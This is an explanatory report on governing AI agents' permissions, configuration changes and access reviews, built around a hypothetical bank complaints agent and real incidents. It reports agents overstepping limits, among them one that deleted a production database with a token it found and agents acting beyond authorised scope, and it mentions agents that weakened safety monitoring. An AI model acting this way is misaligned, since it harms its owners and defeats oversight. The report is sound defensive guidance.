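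OpenClaw keeps dated backups of its main settings file. An investigator can use the last backup from before the incident to approximate the settings at that time, but the full system prompt and the set of tools offered to the model may not survive. Some log entries list those tools but don't include the session, so the investigator has to match entries to sessions by time. OpenClaw also deletes log files older than 24 hours when it starts logging. In the bank's case, the complaint arrived two months later, so those entries would already have been deleted.

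Even a complete record of the configuration would not fully explain the email. Gruber and Hilgert note that an agent can act differently given the same inputs, so rebuilding its past state shows what it could do but may leave more than one explanation for what it did.

### What a code repository leaves out

If the building team keeps the agent's instructions, skills and tool list in a code repository, the repository can supply most of their history. But in the comparison above, it would probably not have recorded the new permissions, the email tool's update or the 214 notes in memory.

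Permissions and tool definitions change in other systems, so the bank would have to export them regularly and store them beside the files from the repository.

Suppliers' model updates are harder to record. A repository can show that the agent's settings named version 5 throughout, but not whether the supplier changed what runs under that name. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) describe a hypothetical case in which a financial adviser's agent steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The regulator can preserve only transcripts and the version names reported to it, and later learns that the supplier has already updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, dated link between an agent's behaviour and the exact model, configuration and stored documents that produced it. They list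 this as an open research problem, so customers can't yet count on getting it.

The bank could look for unrecorded changes by running the agent on the same 100 old complaints every week in a test environment. If the answers shifted suddenly while every recorded part stayed the same, that would suggest something outside the record had changed. One odd answer would mean little, since a model's answers vary from run to run.

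Memory and document stores change while the agent works, so Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to copy them at a known moment. Copies of the complaints agent's stores would contain customers' details, so the bank would have to restrict who can read them and decide how long to keep them.

*KYA* states that its detector does not cover changes in the supplier's model, the environment behind the tools or the documents an agent retrieves. The agent may therefore behave differently even when the checksum matches, because a match shows only that the recorded fields are the same.

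### Agentic Configuration Management

*Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, August 2026) gives the most detailed proposal for such records. It adapts configuration management, a long-established practice in software engineering, to agents. Quessadda-Vial works at the consultancy PwC.

In ACM, every part that affects the agent, such as a prompt, skill, tool, model, workflow or policy, is a configuration item. An item keeps the same identity over time, but any edit creates a new revision with its own identifier and checksum and leaves the earlier revision's content unchanged. Each revision moves in one direction only, from draft to validated, approved, released, deprecated and finally archived.

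Typed links connect the items, for example from an agent to the prompt it uses. A baseline is a fixed list of exact revisions, so it can't refer to "the latest version" of a skill. The model keeps four maps:

- The configuration map shows which revisions make up the agent and how they depend on each other.
- The evolution map shows which revision replaced which.
- The assurance map holds policies and the evidence behind approvals.
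- The runtime map records what happened in each run and links it to the revisions in use.

With these links, an investigator could trace the email in month 8 to the exact version of the reply skill that produced it, and then to the evidence for that version's approval.

ACM also works out which other items a change may affect. If someone edits a prompt, the system marks the prompt as changed and the agent and workflow that depend on it as affected. It follows the links between items until there is nothing new to mark. Each type of link has a rule that determines whether the mark blocks use until someone reassesses the item, only warns, or goes no further. A mark means that someone should evaluate the item again, not that the item is faulty. The organisation has to supply its own rules for when an affected item may run.

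The paper compares ACM with five platforms for running and monitoring AI applications: LangSmith, Langfuse, Helicone, Braintrust and PromptLayer. All five store versions of prompts and trace what happens in each run. None has a built-in baseline for the whole configuration or a map of its dependencies. In total, the table lists eight features that none of the platforms provides. All eight are features of ACM, and several overlap, so the count may overstate how far behind the platforms are. A company could probably assemble some of the eight from tools it already has.

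Quessadda-Vial tested a working version in two ways. The first test ran 27 scenarios on three frameworks for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK). Some scenarios contained deliberate faults for the system to catch, such as a missing dependency or an unapproved change. All 27 ended as expected on all three frameworks. But the scenarios, the expected results and the software all came from the same study, and two scenarios had earlier exposed inconsistencies that led to revisions. The result shows that the software follows its own rules, but it doesn't show that those rules suit a real company.

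The second test measured how far changes spread through a configuration of 11 items. A small change affected two items, and changing the model affected five. The results were the same on every framework and in all five repetitions. In a separate configuration of 13 items, ACM found all nine affected items, while a check of direct dependencies found only six. Quessadda-Vial built that configuration to include indirect dependencies, so the result shows why indirect dependencies matter but not how often companies would miss them.

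Both configurations are far smaller than a large company's. The paper does not test at industrial scale or cover long-term memory, agents that modify how they run, or protocols such as MCP. On CrewAI, the software couldn't read the whole structure, so part of it had to come from a separate description. A right granted in the bank's case system would pose a similar problem, because the agent framework may have no record of it.

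### Version records for each job at Meta

Meta uses a narrower kind of record in a working system. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that looks for the causes of faults in the company's infrastructure. The agent has helped with several thousand incidents and runs several thousand more investigations a month in response to alerts.

When Diviner begins an investigation, it searches short descriptions of the skills, workflows and tools in its registries and chooses the relevant ones. It then loads exact versions and gives each subordinate agent a limited set of tools. The system records the search, the versions chosen and the tools each subordinate agent actually had. If a subordinate agent adds another registered tool during the work, the addition applies only to that agent, and the system tracks it separately.

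A daily snapshot would show every skill the agent could have loaded, while Diviner's record shows which ones it used for a particular job. If the bank kept similar records, it could find every reply that used version 4 of the complaint skill without searching all the emails.

The system behind each tool still checks authorisation for every query, so the registry does not determine what Diviner may read. Ghosh and colleagues warn that replaying an old investigation with saved tool responses cannot reproduce the live permissions or timing. An investigator would therefore still need the permission history. The paper measures how well Diviner diagnoses faults, not how complete its version records are or whether they help auditors.

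### Which changes need fresh approval

The bank can record every change without having someone approve each one. To decide which changes require approval, it needs rules that a program can apply to the differences it finds, rather than relying on people to resubmit an agent after a "significant" change.

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, propose a structured file that lists what an agent may do, so that a program can compare one version with the next. They name several changes that increase an agent's authority: a new tool that can write, broader credentials, persistent memory, external communication and weaker approval requirements. A practical set of triggers for the complaints agent could look like this:

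| Trigger | Example | What the approver should check | Related change that needs only a record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New write access | Refund queue | Whether someone can undo the action, and what information drives it | Read access to another list of branch addresses |
| New class of data | Transaction history | Everywhere the agent could send the data | Another folder of published policies |
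| New outbound channel | External email | Which data could leave through it | A new logo in the fixed acknowledgement |
| New model | The supplier's next version | Results on the same test complaints | A lower spending cap for the same model |
| Edited shared skill | Complaint replies, version 4 | Which agents load it and what each can do | An edit to a draft that no agent loads |
| Weaker limit | Email in the agent's own words | What the old limit prevented | A stricter limit |

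Both changes that made the disclosure possible would have triggered a review. The approver would have seen them together if the request showed all the differences from the baseline rather than only the newest one. Once the approver accepts the configuration as a whole, it becomes the new baseline. If they reject it, the relevant teams restore the previous baseline.

Comparing with the baseline also prevents large changes from going through without approval in small steps. Suppose the bank requires approval for any increase of more than 25% in the agent's €50 refund cap. Five increases of 20% would each avoid approval if the program compared them only with the previous cap, yet together they would raise the cap to 50 × 1.2⁵ ≈ €124. If the program compared them with the baseline, the second increase, to €72, would need approval.

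A threshold that is too low takes up reviewers' time and delays useful work. Suppose the bank has 120 agents and each changes ten times a month. If every change needs a 30-minute review, the bank needs 600 hours a month, or about four full-time reviewers. Reviewers who see 1,200 requests a month may also start approving them out of habit, and teams that can't wait may build agents outside the process. If the triggers select 8% of the changes, the bank could spend two hours on each of those 96 changes and need 192 hours a month.

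Narayanan and Nagaraj treat any edit to a system prompt as a change of model that requires new tests. Their system compares the running prompt's checksum with the registered one every time the agent runs, and suspends the agent if they differ. This would catch a hidden instruction immediately, but it would also stop the bank's complaint handling if someone corrected a spelling mistake without registering the new version. Suspending an agent over such a small edit may be acceptable if it issues refunds but excessive if it summarises meetings.

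If the threshold is too high, harmful combinations go unnoticed until something goes wrong. A rule that covered only new permissions would have missed the lifted email limit and the edited skill. The bank would then pay for investigations and compensation, and those costs are harder to predict than reviewers' hours.

Risk scores can't determine the threshold for fresh approval. Dutta and Moharir rated 13 open-source agents with two formulas that weighted the risks differently. The rankings were fairly similar (correlation 0.73), but the formulas gave the same risk label to only 46% of the agents. The results of a rule such as "reapprove any agent rated high" would therefore depend heavily on the formula. Dutta and Moharir recommend using the scores to sort agents for human review.

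Their comparison program performed better, correctly identifying all 33 changes they made to the agents' files, such as adding a tool or switching off logging. However, it could only detect changes to fields in those files, so it would miss a permission granted by an administrator if nobody updated the file.

Some changes can't wait for an approver. An administrator who suspects an attack should be able to cut off an agent's access immediately and record the reason afterwards. If an urgent repair needs wider access, the bank could grant it for a day and have it expire unless someone approves it. The bank also still needs to check existing permissions periodically, since a permission can become unnecessary without any change to the agent that would trigger fresh approval.

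### Changes made by agents themselves

An agent can change its own configuration by writing to its memory, saving a new skill or editing files it can reach. OpenClaw, for example, adds a file of selected memories to the system prompt, so a note the agent adds to that file becomes part of its later instructions. Gruber and Hilgert found that an investigator can recover earlier versions of such files from the agent's transcript, which records edits the agent makes with its own tools but not edits a user makes directly.

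The complaints agent might save "refund customers who mention a lawyer" to its memory after one unusual case, then apply the rule to everyone. No person wrote the note, and no permission has changed. *AGL-1* warns that errors can persist for a long time in memory that lacks versions, expiry dates or a way to undo changes. It recommends that every memory have a known source and that people be able to correct it.

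Approving each of the agent's 214 notes would be impractical. The bank could let the agent save facts about an open case without approval, which expire when the case closes, but require a person to approve any general rule before it affects other cases. The agent might not label a rule correctly, so its software would have to enforce the difference by storing case facts and general rules separately.

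Diviner separates temporary from lasting changes in a similar way. The agent can revise its plan during an investigation, but this doesn't alter the shared workflow. Afterwards, the system can propose a new or edited skill based on what went wrong. It tests the proposal on past incidents, using only the information available at the time of each incident, and checks that other results don't get noticeably worse. The skill's owner sees the exact edit, the reasons for it and the test results before deciding whether to approve it. An approved edit becomes a new version that the owner can reverse.

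By October 2026, Diviner had completed more than 100 of these cycles and proposed about 30 new skills. Owners accepted 90% of the proposals that reached them, but automatic checks had already removed the weaker ones. Ghosh and colleagues report that the quality of updated skills rose by 20–40%. They caution that these early before-and-after measurements cover few incidents and don't prove that the updates help with future incidents.

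The agent should have no access to some parts of its setup, including its limits, its logs and the stored baseline. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. An agent that could edit its baseline could hide any drift by changing the baseline to match its current state. The bank should therefore run the comparison program and store the baseline under accounts that the agent can't use. No agent should be able to approve its own changes.

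## Reviewing and removing access, and what happens when it is left in place

In an access review, someone checks each of an agent's permissions and renews or removes it.

### One review, step by step

Suppose the bank reviews its complaints agent in month 12. The review has six steps:

1. List every permission the agent holds, in every connected system.
2. List the permissions it used over a set period, here the last 90 days.
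3. Compare the two lists.
4. Ask the owner of each use whether the agent still needs the permission.
5. Remove what nobody needs, in a way that an administrator can quickly reverse.
6. Watch for failures.

The bank moved refunds to another agent in month 9 and withdrew this agent's access to transaction history, but nobody withdrew its access to the refund queue. The product team has since cancelled its weekly fault report. The agent has also gained access to an archive of closed complaints, which it needs for a yearly report to the regulator.

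| Permission | Uses in 90 days | What the owner says | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read complaint queue | 9,200 | Needed | Keep |
| Read policy library | 6,100 | Needed | Keep |
| Read customer records | 8,700 | Needed | Keep |
| Read complaints archive | 0 | Needed for the yearly report | Keep |
| Write to case system | 8,900 | Needed | Keep |
| Send external email | 8,400 | Needed | Keep |
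| Write to shared reports folder | 13 | Report cancelled, but nobody stopped the weekly job | Remove |
| Write to refund queue | 0 | Another agent does this now | Remove |

The gap between what an agent holds and what it uses can be expressed as a fraction:

Unused share = permissions granted but not used ÷ permissions granted

The figure here is 2 ÷ 8 = 25%. Removing whatever the agent didn't use would be a mistake in this case, even though it would improve the figure. The table compares that approach with the owners' decisions, again counting the routes from sources to outlets.

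| | Permissions left | Unused share | Routes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the review | 8 | 25% | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Remove everything unused | 6 | 0% | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Remove what the owners no longer need | 6 | 17% | 4 × 2 = 8 |

The automatic rule gets a perfect score, but the yearly report would fail, and the agent could still copy customer records into the widely shared reports folder. The agent used that folder every week, so there was no reason in the usage data to question its access to the folder.

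If the review period is too short, a permission that is still needed can look unused. Amazon's Security Hub, which gathers security findings for Amazon's cloud customers, looks for permissions unused over a fixed 90 days, according to AWS. A permission that an agent uses on one day a year would appear unused for about 275 days a year. For jobs that run yearly, the bank could look back 13 months instead.

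The unused share also depends on what counts as one permission. If the agent's eight permissions cover 40 separate actions and it uses ten of them, the share is 75% instead of 25%. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings* explains that the tool can detect any unused service but only some unused actions. The measure is therefore more useful for following one agent over time than for comparing two companies.

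Removing access can cause problems that are easy to miss. An agent that loses a permission may return an error, or it may carry on with less information, as the contract agent did when it treated hidden bank details as missing. The bank should therefore check the agent's results as well as its error messages until every regular job has run at least once.

### Amazon's guidance for agents on its cloud

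AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* advises companies to review riskier agents more often, but doesn't specify intervals. Agents with broad permissions, write access to production data or tools that change things need frequent reviews, while agents that only provide information need fewer.

Reviewing only the riskiest agents every quarter can save a lot of work. If the bank has 120 agents with eight permissions each, reviewing every permission quarterly takes 3,840 decisions a year, or 320 hours at five minutes each. Reviewing the 20 riskiest agents quarterly and the other 100 yearly takes 1,440 decisions, or 120 hours.

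AWS also wants an immediate alert to the security team whenever someone changes an agent's permissions, and a weekly check of the findings from its scanning software. It considers both software and people necessary. Software can scan every account daily, but it can't tell whether an unused permission is for work that starts next month. AWS names five bad practices:

- reviewing permissions only once a year or after an incident
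- reviewing every agent equally often, whatever its risk
- reviewing dozens or hundreds of roles by hand, without software
- treating the software's findings as information instead of as things to fix
- learning about permission changes only at the next scheduled review

Almost every step relies on AWS's own products, which analyse permissions on its cloud. If the bank's case system comes from another supplier, someone has to check the agent's permissions there separately.

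Even a daily scan can be slow to find an unneeded permission. With a 90-day window, it would flag access to the refund queue about three months after the agent's last refund. Whoever moved refunds to the other agent could have removed the permission the same day, so it makes sense to remove permissions when someone decides an agent no longer needs them, and to use the review to catch what people forgot.

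### Reviews that change nothing

Reviewers can sign off every permission on time without removing any. Approving a permission takes one click, while refusing one means finding out what it does and perhaps arguing with its owner.

There is little evidence on how often reviewers approve everything. The closest is a survey of 202 IT and security leaders that the analyst firm EMA ran for Cequence, a company that sells security for AI agents. The respondents worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agentic AI. Although 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, only 33% gave agents the least access that would do the job. The rest used broad standing permissions that they reviewed periodically, rarely or never. Cequence combines those three answers, so the survey doesn't show how many organisations reviewed access or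 removed any.

The bank could test its reviewers by planting harmless, unneeded permissions, such as the right to read an empty folder. If it plants 20 and the reviewers remove five, they are catching about a quarter of what they should. The overall removal rate is less informative, because reviewers who remove 2% of permissions might be careless or might have found little to remove.

Fear of breaking live work is another obstacle. Most security teams already know roughly which permissions are unused but lack a way to act "without breaking something", according to *Why IAM Access Analyzer Tells You About Unused Permissions* by Sonrai Security, which sells cloud security products. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, that organisations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely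 comes". The bank can reduce the risk by trying each removal on a test copy of the agent first, then making the change at a quiet hour with an administrator on hand to reverse it.

A review also needs someone who knows what the agent is for. When an agent's sponsor leaves the organisation, Microsoft's Entra directory automatically transfers the role to the sponsor's manager. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that the manager is not told unless the organisation has set up notifications. The agent keeps its permissions, and a search for agents without owners would miss it because the directory still shows a named sponsor. Asking each sponsor to confirm the role every few months would expose the problem.

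Organisations in the EMA survey had paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots. Cequence says many of these pilots left working credentials behind, but gives no count.

### Access that ends unless someone renews it

If nobody acts on a periodic review, the agent usually keeps its access, but access with an expiry date ends unless someone extends it. Microsoft lets administrators grant an agent's access through "access packages", which can require approval and can expire. The agent's sponsor receives a notice as the expiry date approaches and can request an extension, which may need fresh approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses the access. Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments* contrasts these packages with direct grants, which last indefinitely and bypass approval.

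An organisation can go further and issue access for a single task. The table compares the options for the complaints archive, assuming the yearly report takes two days.

| Arrangement | Days of access a year | If nobody acts | Likely problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standing access with a yearly review | 365 | Access stays | The reviewer renews it without checking |
| A 30-day grant | 30 | Access ends | Work stops, or someone extends it out of habit |
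| Access for each task | 2 | Access ends with the task | The task fails for lack of a permission, or the grant is too broad |

Granting access for shorter periods helps most with permissions that an agent rarely needs. The complaints agent reads the complaint queue all day, so granting that permission task by task would remove it only briefly between tasks. Per-task access also requires some way to decide which permissions each task needs. In the mail experiment by Yu and colleagues, where expiring permissions stopped the planted message, the researchers supplied that information themselves. A related control is to check an agent's authorisation each time it attempts an action, which 34% of organisations in the EMA survey said they did.

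Expiry also limits what an agent can do with a forgotten credential. In April 2026, an agent working for a customer of the cloud provider Railway deleted the customer's production database. According to Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent used a long-lived token, or access key, that it found on the user's computer. The token gave access to the customer's whole account, but the customer's founder, quoted by The Daily WTF, said the company had created it only to manage web domains and didn't know it could delete data.

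Railway recovered the database and now delays such deletions by 48 hours so that customers can undo them. A short-lived token might have expired before the agent found it, and one with narrower permissions would not have allowed the deletion, even if it was new. A review of the agent's own account would probably have missed the token. To find it, someone would have had to search the computer for stored keys and check what each one allowed.

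### Where the 76% and 17% figures come from

In Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026), 76% of organisations with over-privileged AI had had incidents, compared with 17% of those that grant only the access a task needs (least privilege). This widely reported comparison suggests that excessive access causes harm. Teleport, which sells software for managing access, commissioned telephone interviews in December 2025 with 205 infrastructure security leaders at organisations with 500 to more than 10,000 employees.

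The interviewers asked respondents how their AI systems' access compared with what a person doing the same work would get, but nobody inspected the systems' permissions. In response, 70% said the systems had more access, though most of these said only "slightly" more. Teleport doesn't explain exactly how it formed its two groups, but it probably used the answers to this question. If 70% of organisations had an incident rate of 76% and 30% had a rate of 17%, the overall rate would be 0.70 × 76 + 0.30 × 17 ≈ 58%, close to the 59% of all respondents who had or suspected an AI-related incident. The 76% therefore seems to include suspected incidents, which made up 24 of those 59 percentage points.

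The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since the groups would have had about 144 and 61 members. But organisations that use AI more may both grant it more access and have more incidents. Teleport attributes the high incident rate in financial services, 84%, to these firms probably being further along in adopting AI. It also found a rate of 72% among organisations that were confident in their AI deployment and 33% among the rest, though confidence probably did not cause the additional incidents.

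Heavier use of AI could explain a good part of the gap in incident rates, but probably not all of it. Suppose, for illustration, that heavy users have an 80% chance of an incident and light users 10%, whatever access they grant. If heavy users made up 94% of the over-privileged group and only 10% of the other, the incident rates would be 76% and 17% even though access had no effect, but such a lopsided split seems unlikely.

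Hindsight could explain some of the rest. A security leader whose AI system has just caused an incident has a good reason to decide that it had too much access, while a leader who has had no incidents may never have checked.

Narrower access probably still reduces harm, because an agent can't delete a database it has no permission to delete. But the survey can't show by how much, so the two figures don't justify expecting a company's incidents to fall to less than a quarter of their current level when it tightens permissions. A better test would be to narrow access for a random half of a company's agents and compare the two groups' incidents over the next year.

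### How many organisations can audit their agents

Illumio, which sells software for limiting connections inside networks, published a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in October 2026. Zorz reports that 70% said AI now decides and acts on its own in cases where they would have insisted on a person's approval a year earlier. An organisation that had dropped one minor approval could also answer yes, so the figure doesn't show that 70% let agents do everything without sign-off.

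In the same survey, 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Because the second figure excludes partial coverage, an organisation that can audit 95% of its agents' actions is grouped with one that keeps no logs.

Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, reports that 76% of respondents had at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year. Teleport's figure is the same only by coincidence, as it measures something else. Illumio's total includes the 35% who said AI had made a recommendation that would have created a risk if followed. More relevant to access, 26% said an AI agent or tool had connected to systems without security approval, and 24% said AI had accessed data it should not have reached. The survey also found that 26% were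 comfortable letting AI grant or revoke access permissions unsupervised. That could speed up reviews, but the AI would itself need very broad rights.

A larger survey by Palo Alto Networks, which also sells security products, covered 2,800 security executives and practitioners in ten countries. Two in five organisations, and 46% of those in financial services, could not reconstruct what an AI agent had done, according to *Palo Alto Networks report finds organizations struggle to track and secure AI* (Riley, 2026).

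One reason is that 53% said their systems log agent activity under a developer's identity or access token. This also undermines the second step of an access review, because reviewers can't tell from the log whether the agent or the developer used a permission.

Removing access was also slow. About 60% of organisations needed manual work to revoke access for nonhuman identities, and they took an average of 2.5 days to revoke or replace compromised developer credentials, keys or pipeline secrets.

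TechInformed reports that 65% of respondents to the EMA survey said an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access. Of all respondents, 29% reported a measurable effect on the organisation and 36% said they caught the problem before it had a material effect. The survey relies on what respondents noticed and remembered, so organisations with poor records may have under-reported these incidents.

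### The Kiro outage at Amazon

In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud service failed after engineers used Kiro, the company's AI coding tool, to make changes. The outage lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises a February 2026 Financial Times report. Kiro had operator-level permissions, and no second person had to approve its changes.

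Amazon disputed the report in a post titled *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*. It said the interruption affected only one service in one of AWS's 39 regions, Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. It blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and said the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual action. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. It called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

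In both accounts, the access was too broad. In a statement quoted by The Stack, Amazon said the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected". The accounts differ mainly on whether the AI tool matters. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage. But a senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the AI resolve an issue "without intervention", and called the outages "entirely foreseeable". Letting the tool work unsupervised removed a chance to stop the damage that the role made possible.

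More visibility might have prevented this outage, but only if someone had acted on it. A review of the engineer's role could have revealed its excessive permissions beforehand, provided the reviewer asked what an agent might do with them. A list of agents would not have helped much, because the permissions belonged to the role, and a log of the tool's actions would only have explained the outage afterwards. Usage data might have been misleading, since engineers may sometimes need to delete and rebuild systems themselves. Peer review could have stopped the change even if nobody had noticed that the role was too broad.

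### The Vercel breach

In April 2026, Vercel, which hosts web applications and provides tools for building them, disclosed that an intruder had entered its internal systems. SiliconANGLE's *Developer tooling provider Vercel discloses breach that exposed some users' data* (2026) reported that the intruder stole a limited amount of customer data. The intruder used access that an employee had given to an AI product, and no agent misbehaved.

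Context.ai's product let AI agents act in a user's other applications. Vercel was not a customer, but at least one employee appears to have signed up with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026). Vercel's settings appear to have allowed this. An intruder then broke into Context.ai's systems and probably stole the tokens that gave the product access to its users' accounts.

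Vercel (2026) reports that the intruder then took over the employee's Google Workspace account and, through it, their Vercel account. From there, the intruder reached internal systems and read stored customer settings that had not been marked as sensitive. Such settings can include passwords and keys. Vercel told affected customers to replace their credentials immediately, and closed the incident in October.

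Context.ai had detected the break-in in March and shut down the product, but learned only in April that the intruder had probably taken users' tokens. Shutting down a product does not by itself cancel tokens someone has already copied. The accounts' owners or administrators have to revoke them, which they can do only if they know the connection exists.

A regular review of the outside apps connected to employees' accounts had a real chance of preventing this breach. If it had taken place between the employee's sign-up and the theft, it could have found the "Allow All" grant, and removing the grant then would have left no working token to steal. Vercel now advises other administrators to check for the same app. A setting that blocked employees from granting such broad access would have worked from the start, without anyone having to find the connection.

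## How responsibility is divided among technology, risk and business teams

To control an agent's access, an organisation needs people who understand the agent's work and people who can change the systems it uses. In a large organisation, these people usually belong to different teams, and some work for suppliers.

### Who can see, change and stop what

The table shows a typical division for the bank's complaints agent. The platform team here includes the administrators of connected systems, such as email.

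| Team | Can usually see | Can change | Can stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business owner | The agent's purpose and results, customers' reactions | What the bank asks the agent to do | Nothing directly |
| Agent builders | Instructions, skills, tool list, test results | All of these | New sessions of the agent |
| Platform team | Running agents, their versions, limits in connected systems | Hosting, shared tools, limits | Any agent on its platform, or one system's connection to an agent |
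| Identity team | Accounts and their roles in the company directory | Accounts, roles, expiry dates | Everything that signs in with the account |
| Security | Sign-ins, network traffic, alerts | Monitoring and blocking rules | Network connections and, in an emergency, accounts |
| Risk and compliance | The approval file, risk rating and reported incidents | Conditions of approval | The approval, though the agent may keep running |
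| Internal audit | Any record it asks for, usually for a sample of agents | Nothing | Nothing |
| Supplier | Its own model or tool, and sometimes the data customers send it | The model or the tool's code | Its own service |

The business owner can tell that the agent's replies are bad but can't switch it off. The platform, identity and security teams can, but they may not know what work would stop. Internal audit doesn't make changes itself because it has to stay independent of the work it checks.

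JPMorganChase (2026) notes in its response to an FSB consultation that what the bank's teams can see of a purchased agent may depend on what the supplier discloses.

### One change to the complaints agent, team by team

The leak of payments in month 8 became possible when the bank let the complaints agent, which could already read transaction history, write its own emails. This is how that change might have passed through the teams:

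| Team | What it knew and did | Information lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business owner | The head of complaints knew that customers disliked the acknowledgement, and approved free-text replies | Nobody had told them about the access to transaction history, which the payments team had requested |
| Agent builders | Knew every tool the agent had; rewrote its instructions and sent the mail administrators a ticket | The ticket asked for free text but didn't list what the agent could read |
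| Platform team | The mail administrators saw an approved ticket and lifted the limit | The ticket didn't explain why the bank had set the limit |
| Identity team | Knew that the agent could both read transactions and send email | Received no notice, because no permission changed |
| Security | Saw a known account sending email to customers, as usual | Didn't know what the emails were supposed to contain |
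| Risk and compliance | Had the month 6 baseline, which assumed a fixed acknowledgement | Received no notice that this had changed |
| Internal audit | Later checked the ticket and found an approver's name | The ticket didn't show what the approver had known |
| Supplier | The email tool's publisher added attachments in the same month | Didn't know what the bank's agent used the tool for |

The bank had all the information it needed to refuse the change, but the two people who decided, the head of complaints and a mail administrator, had none of it. The builders and the identity team knew what the agent could read, and the risk team knew why the limit existed.

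### How the division weakens control

Each team may do its own job properly and still miss a problem with an agent. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (Iyer, 2026) points out that software companies usually make the team that owns a component responsible for its faults. This works if someone can trace a fault to a line of code, but a harmful action by an agent may involve the model, the person who wrote its instructions, the owner of a tool and the manager who approved the agent.

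Iyer argues that the worst failures occur where one team's output becomes another's input. Iyer's example is Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that compared people's benefits with an average of their yearly income. The debt-recovery system treated this average as what people had earned each fortnight, and raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not an AI model, but the next system could treat an agent's guess as fact in the same way.

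Iyer also scored how well different kinds of team would detect, contain and escalate a set of invented failures. Teams that run agents scored lowest, but this result depends on assuming that they have no named owners for tool definitions, chains of actions and the boundaries between teams. When Iyer reversed that assumption, the main finding disappeared. The exercise supports assigning such owners, but it doesn't show how many companies lack them.

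In interviews for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), some professionals said that departments didn't want responsibility for AI compliance and thought it belonged to another department. Technical staff talked mostly about weaknesses in the system, while staff in areas such as marketing looked to suppliers or the compliance department. Compliance teams were often cut off from the operations they were supposed to oversee.

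Approvals can also rest on outdated facts. The head of complaints relied on an approval file that didn't mention transaction history. The mail administrators then took the head's approval to mean that someone had considered the risk. A third approver who read the same ticket would have added no new information.

Stopping the whole agent may require authority that nobody has. Suppose an employee notices the misdirected payments while the agent is still handling complaints, refunds and fault reports. The mail administrators can block its emails, but it could still copy payments into the shared reports folder. The identity team can disable its account, but that would also stop refunds. The head of complaints has authority to pause complaint replies but not refunds, and the head of payments has no sign that anything is wrong. Practitioners interviewed by Elsayed and Jones feared agents "tasking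 themselves indefinitely" with no clear owner to shut them down.

While the teams work out who may decide, the agent keeps running. The complaints agent sent 8,400 emails in the 90 days before its review, about 93 a day, so each day's delay could expose more customers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that a failure among agents can spread faster than people can intervene, and that escalation procedures designed for human speed can become overloaded. Stopping the agent doesn't undo what other teams have already done with its output, so the payments team would have to recover any wrong refunds it has paid separately.

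AI developers have the same problem. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) analyses incidents in which agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google caused security problems. It argues that the team running the isolated test environment can't be solely responsible for security if the test also relies on shared identity, cloud and monitoring systems. It recommends that, before a high-risk test, the laboratory approve a document that states, among other things, which services the model can reach, which safeguards are off and who has authority to stop the test.

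### What APRA found in Australia

APRA (2026), which regulates Australia's banks, insurers and pension funds, described similar weaknesses in an April letter to all the firms it supervises. In late 2025, it had examined how a group of large banks, insurers and pension fund trustees used AI. All were adopting it, for purposes such as software engineering, claims triage and loan applications.

| Area | What APRA found | What it expects |
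| --- | --- | --- |
| Boards | Strong interest in AI's benefits, but many boards lacked the technical knowledge to challenge management and relied too much on suppliers' presentations | Enough understanding to set direction and challenge management; a strategy that fits the firm's appetite for risk, with triggers for action when AI doesn't work as expected |
| Security | Access management not yet adapted to AI agents; gaps in security testing; change controls under strain from AI-assisted software development | Strong control of privileged access, prompt security updates, testing of AI-generated code, controls over agents, and a fallback where AI supports critical operations |
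| Governance | Few firms had put their AI governance into practice; weak monitoring, change management and retirement of AI after launch | Owners for every stage from design to retirement, an inventory of AI tooling and use cases, human involvement in high-risk decisions, and staff training |
| Suppliers | Some firms relied heavily on one supplier, and few had tested a way to leave; contracts often said little about audits, model updates or incidents | A map of the whole supply chain, contracts that give enough transparency, and realistic exit plans |
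| Change and assurance | Fragmented methods, checks at a single point in time or on samples, and risk and audit teams short of the necessary skills | Checks that cover all the relevant kinds of risk together, technically capable risk and audit teams, and continuous monitoring in proportion to the use's importance |

APRA notes that AI can raise risks in many areas at once, including cyber security, data, privacy, purchasing and change control. Separate teams often carry out assurance (checking that controls work) in these areas with separate methods, and the combined result may not give the organisation enough confidence in its controls. In the bank's case, the mail team, the identity team and internal audit could all have reported that their controls worked.

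APRA considers periodic and sample-based checks poorly suited to models whose behaviour can change over time. Few firms monitored their AI continuously, and checks often lagged behind new deployments, especially for agents and AI-written code. Firms also relied on policies and on detecting staff's use of unapproved AI tools afterwards, rather than on technical restrictions that could have prevented it.

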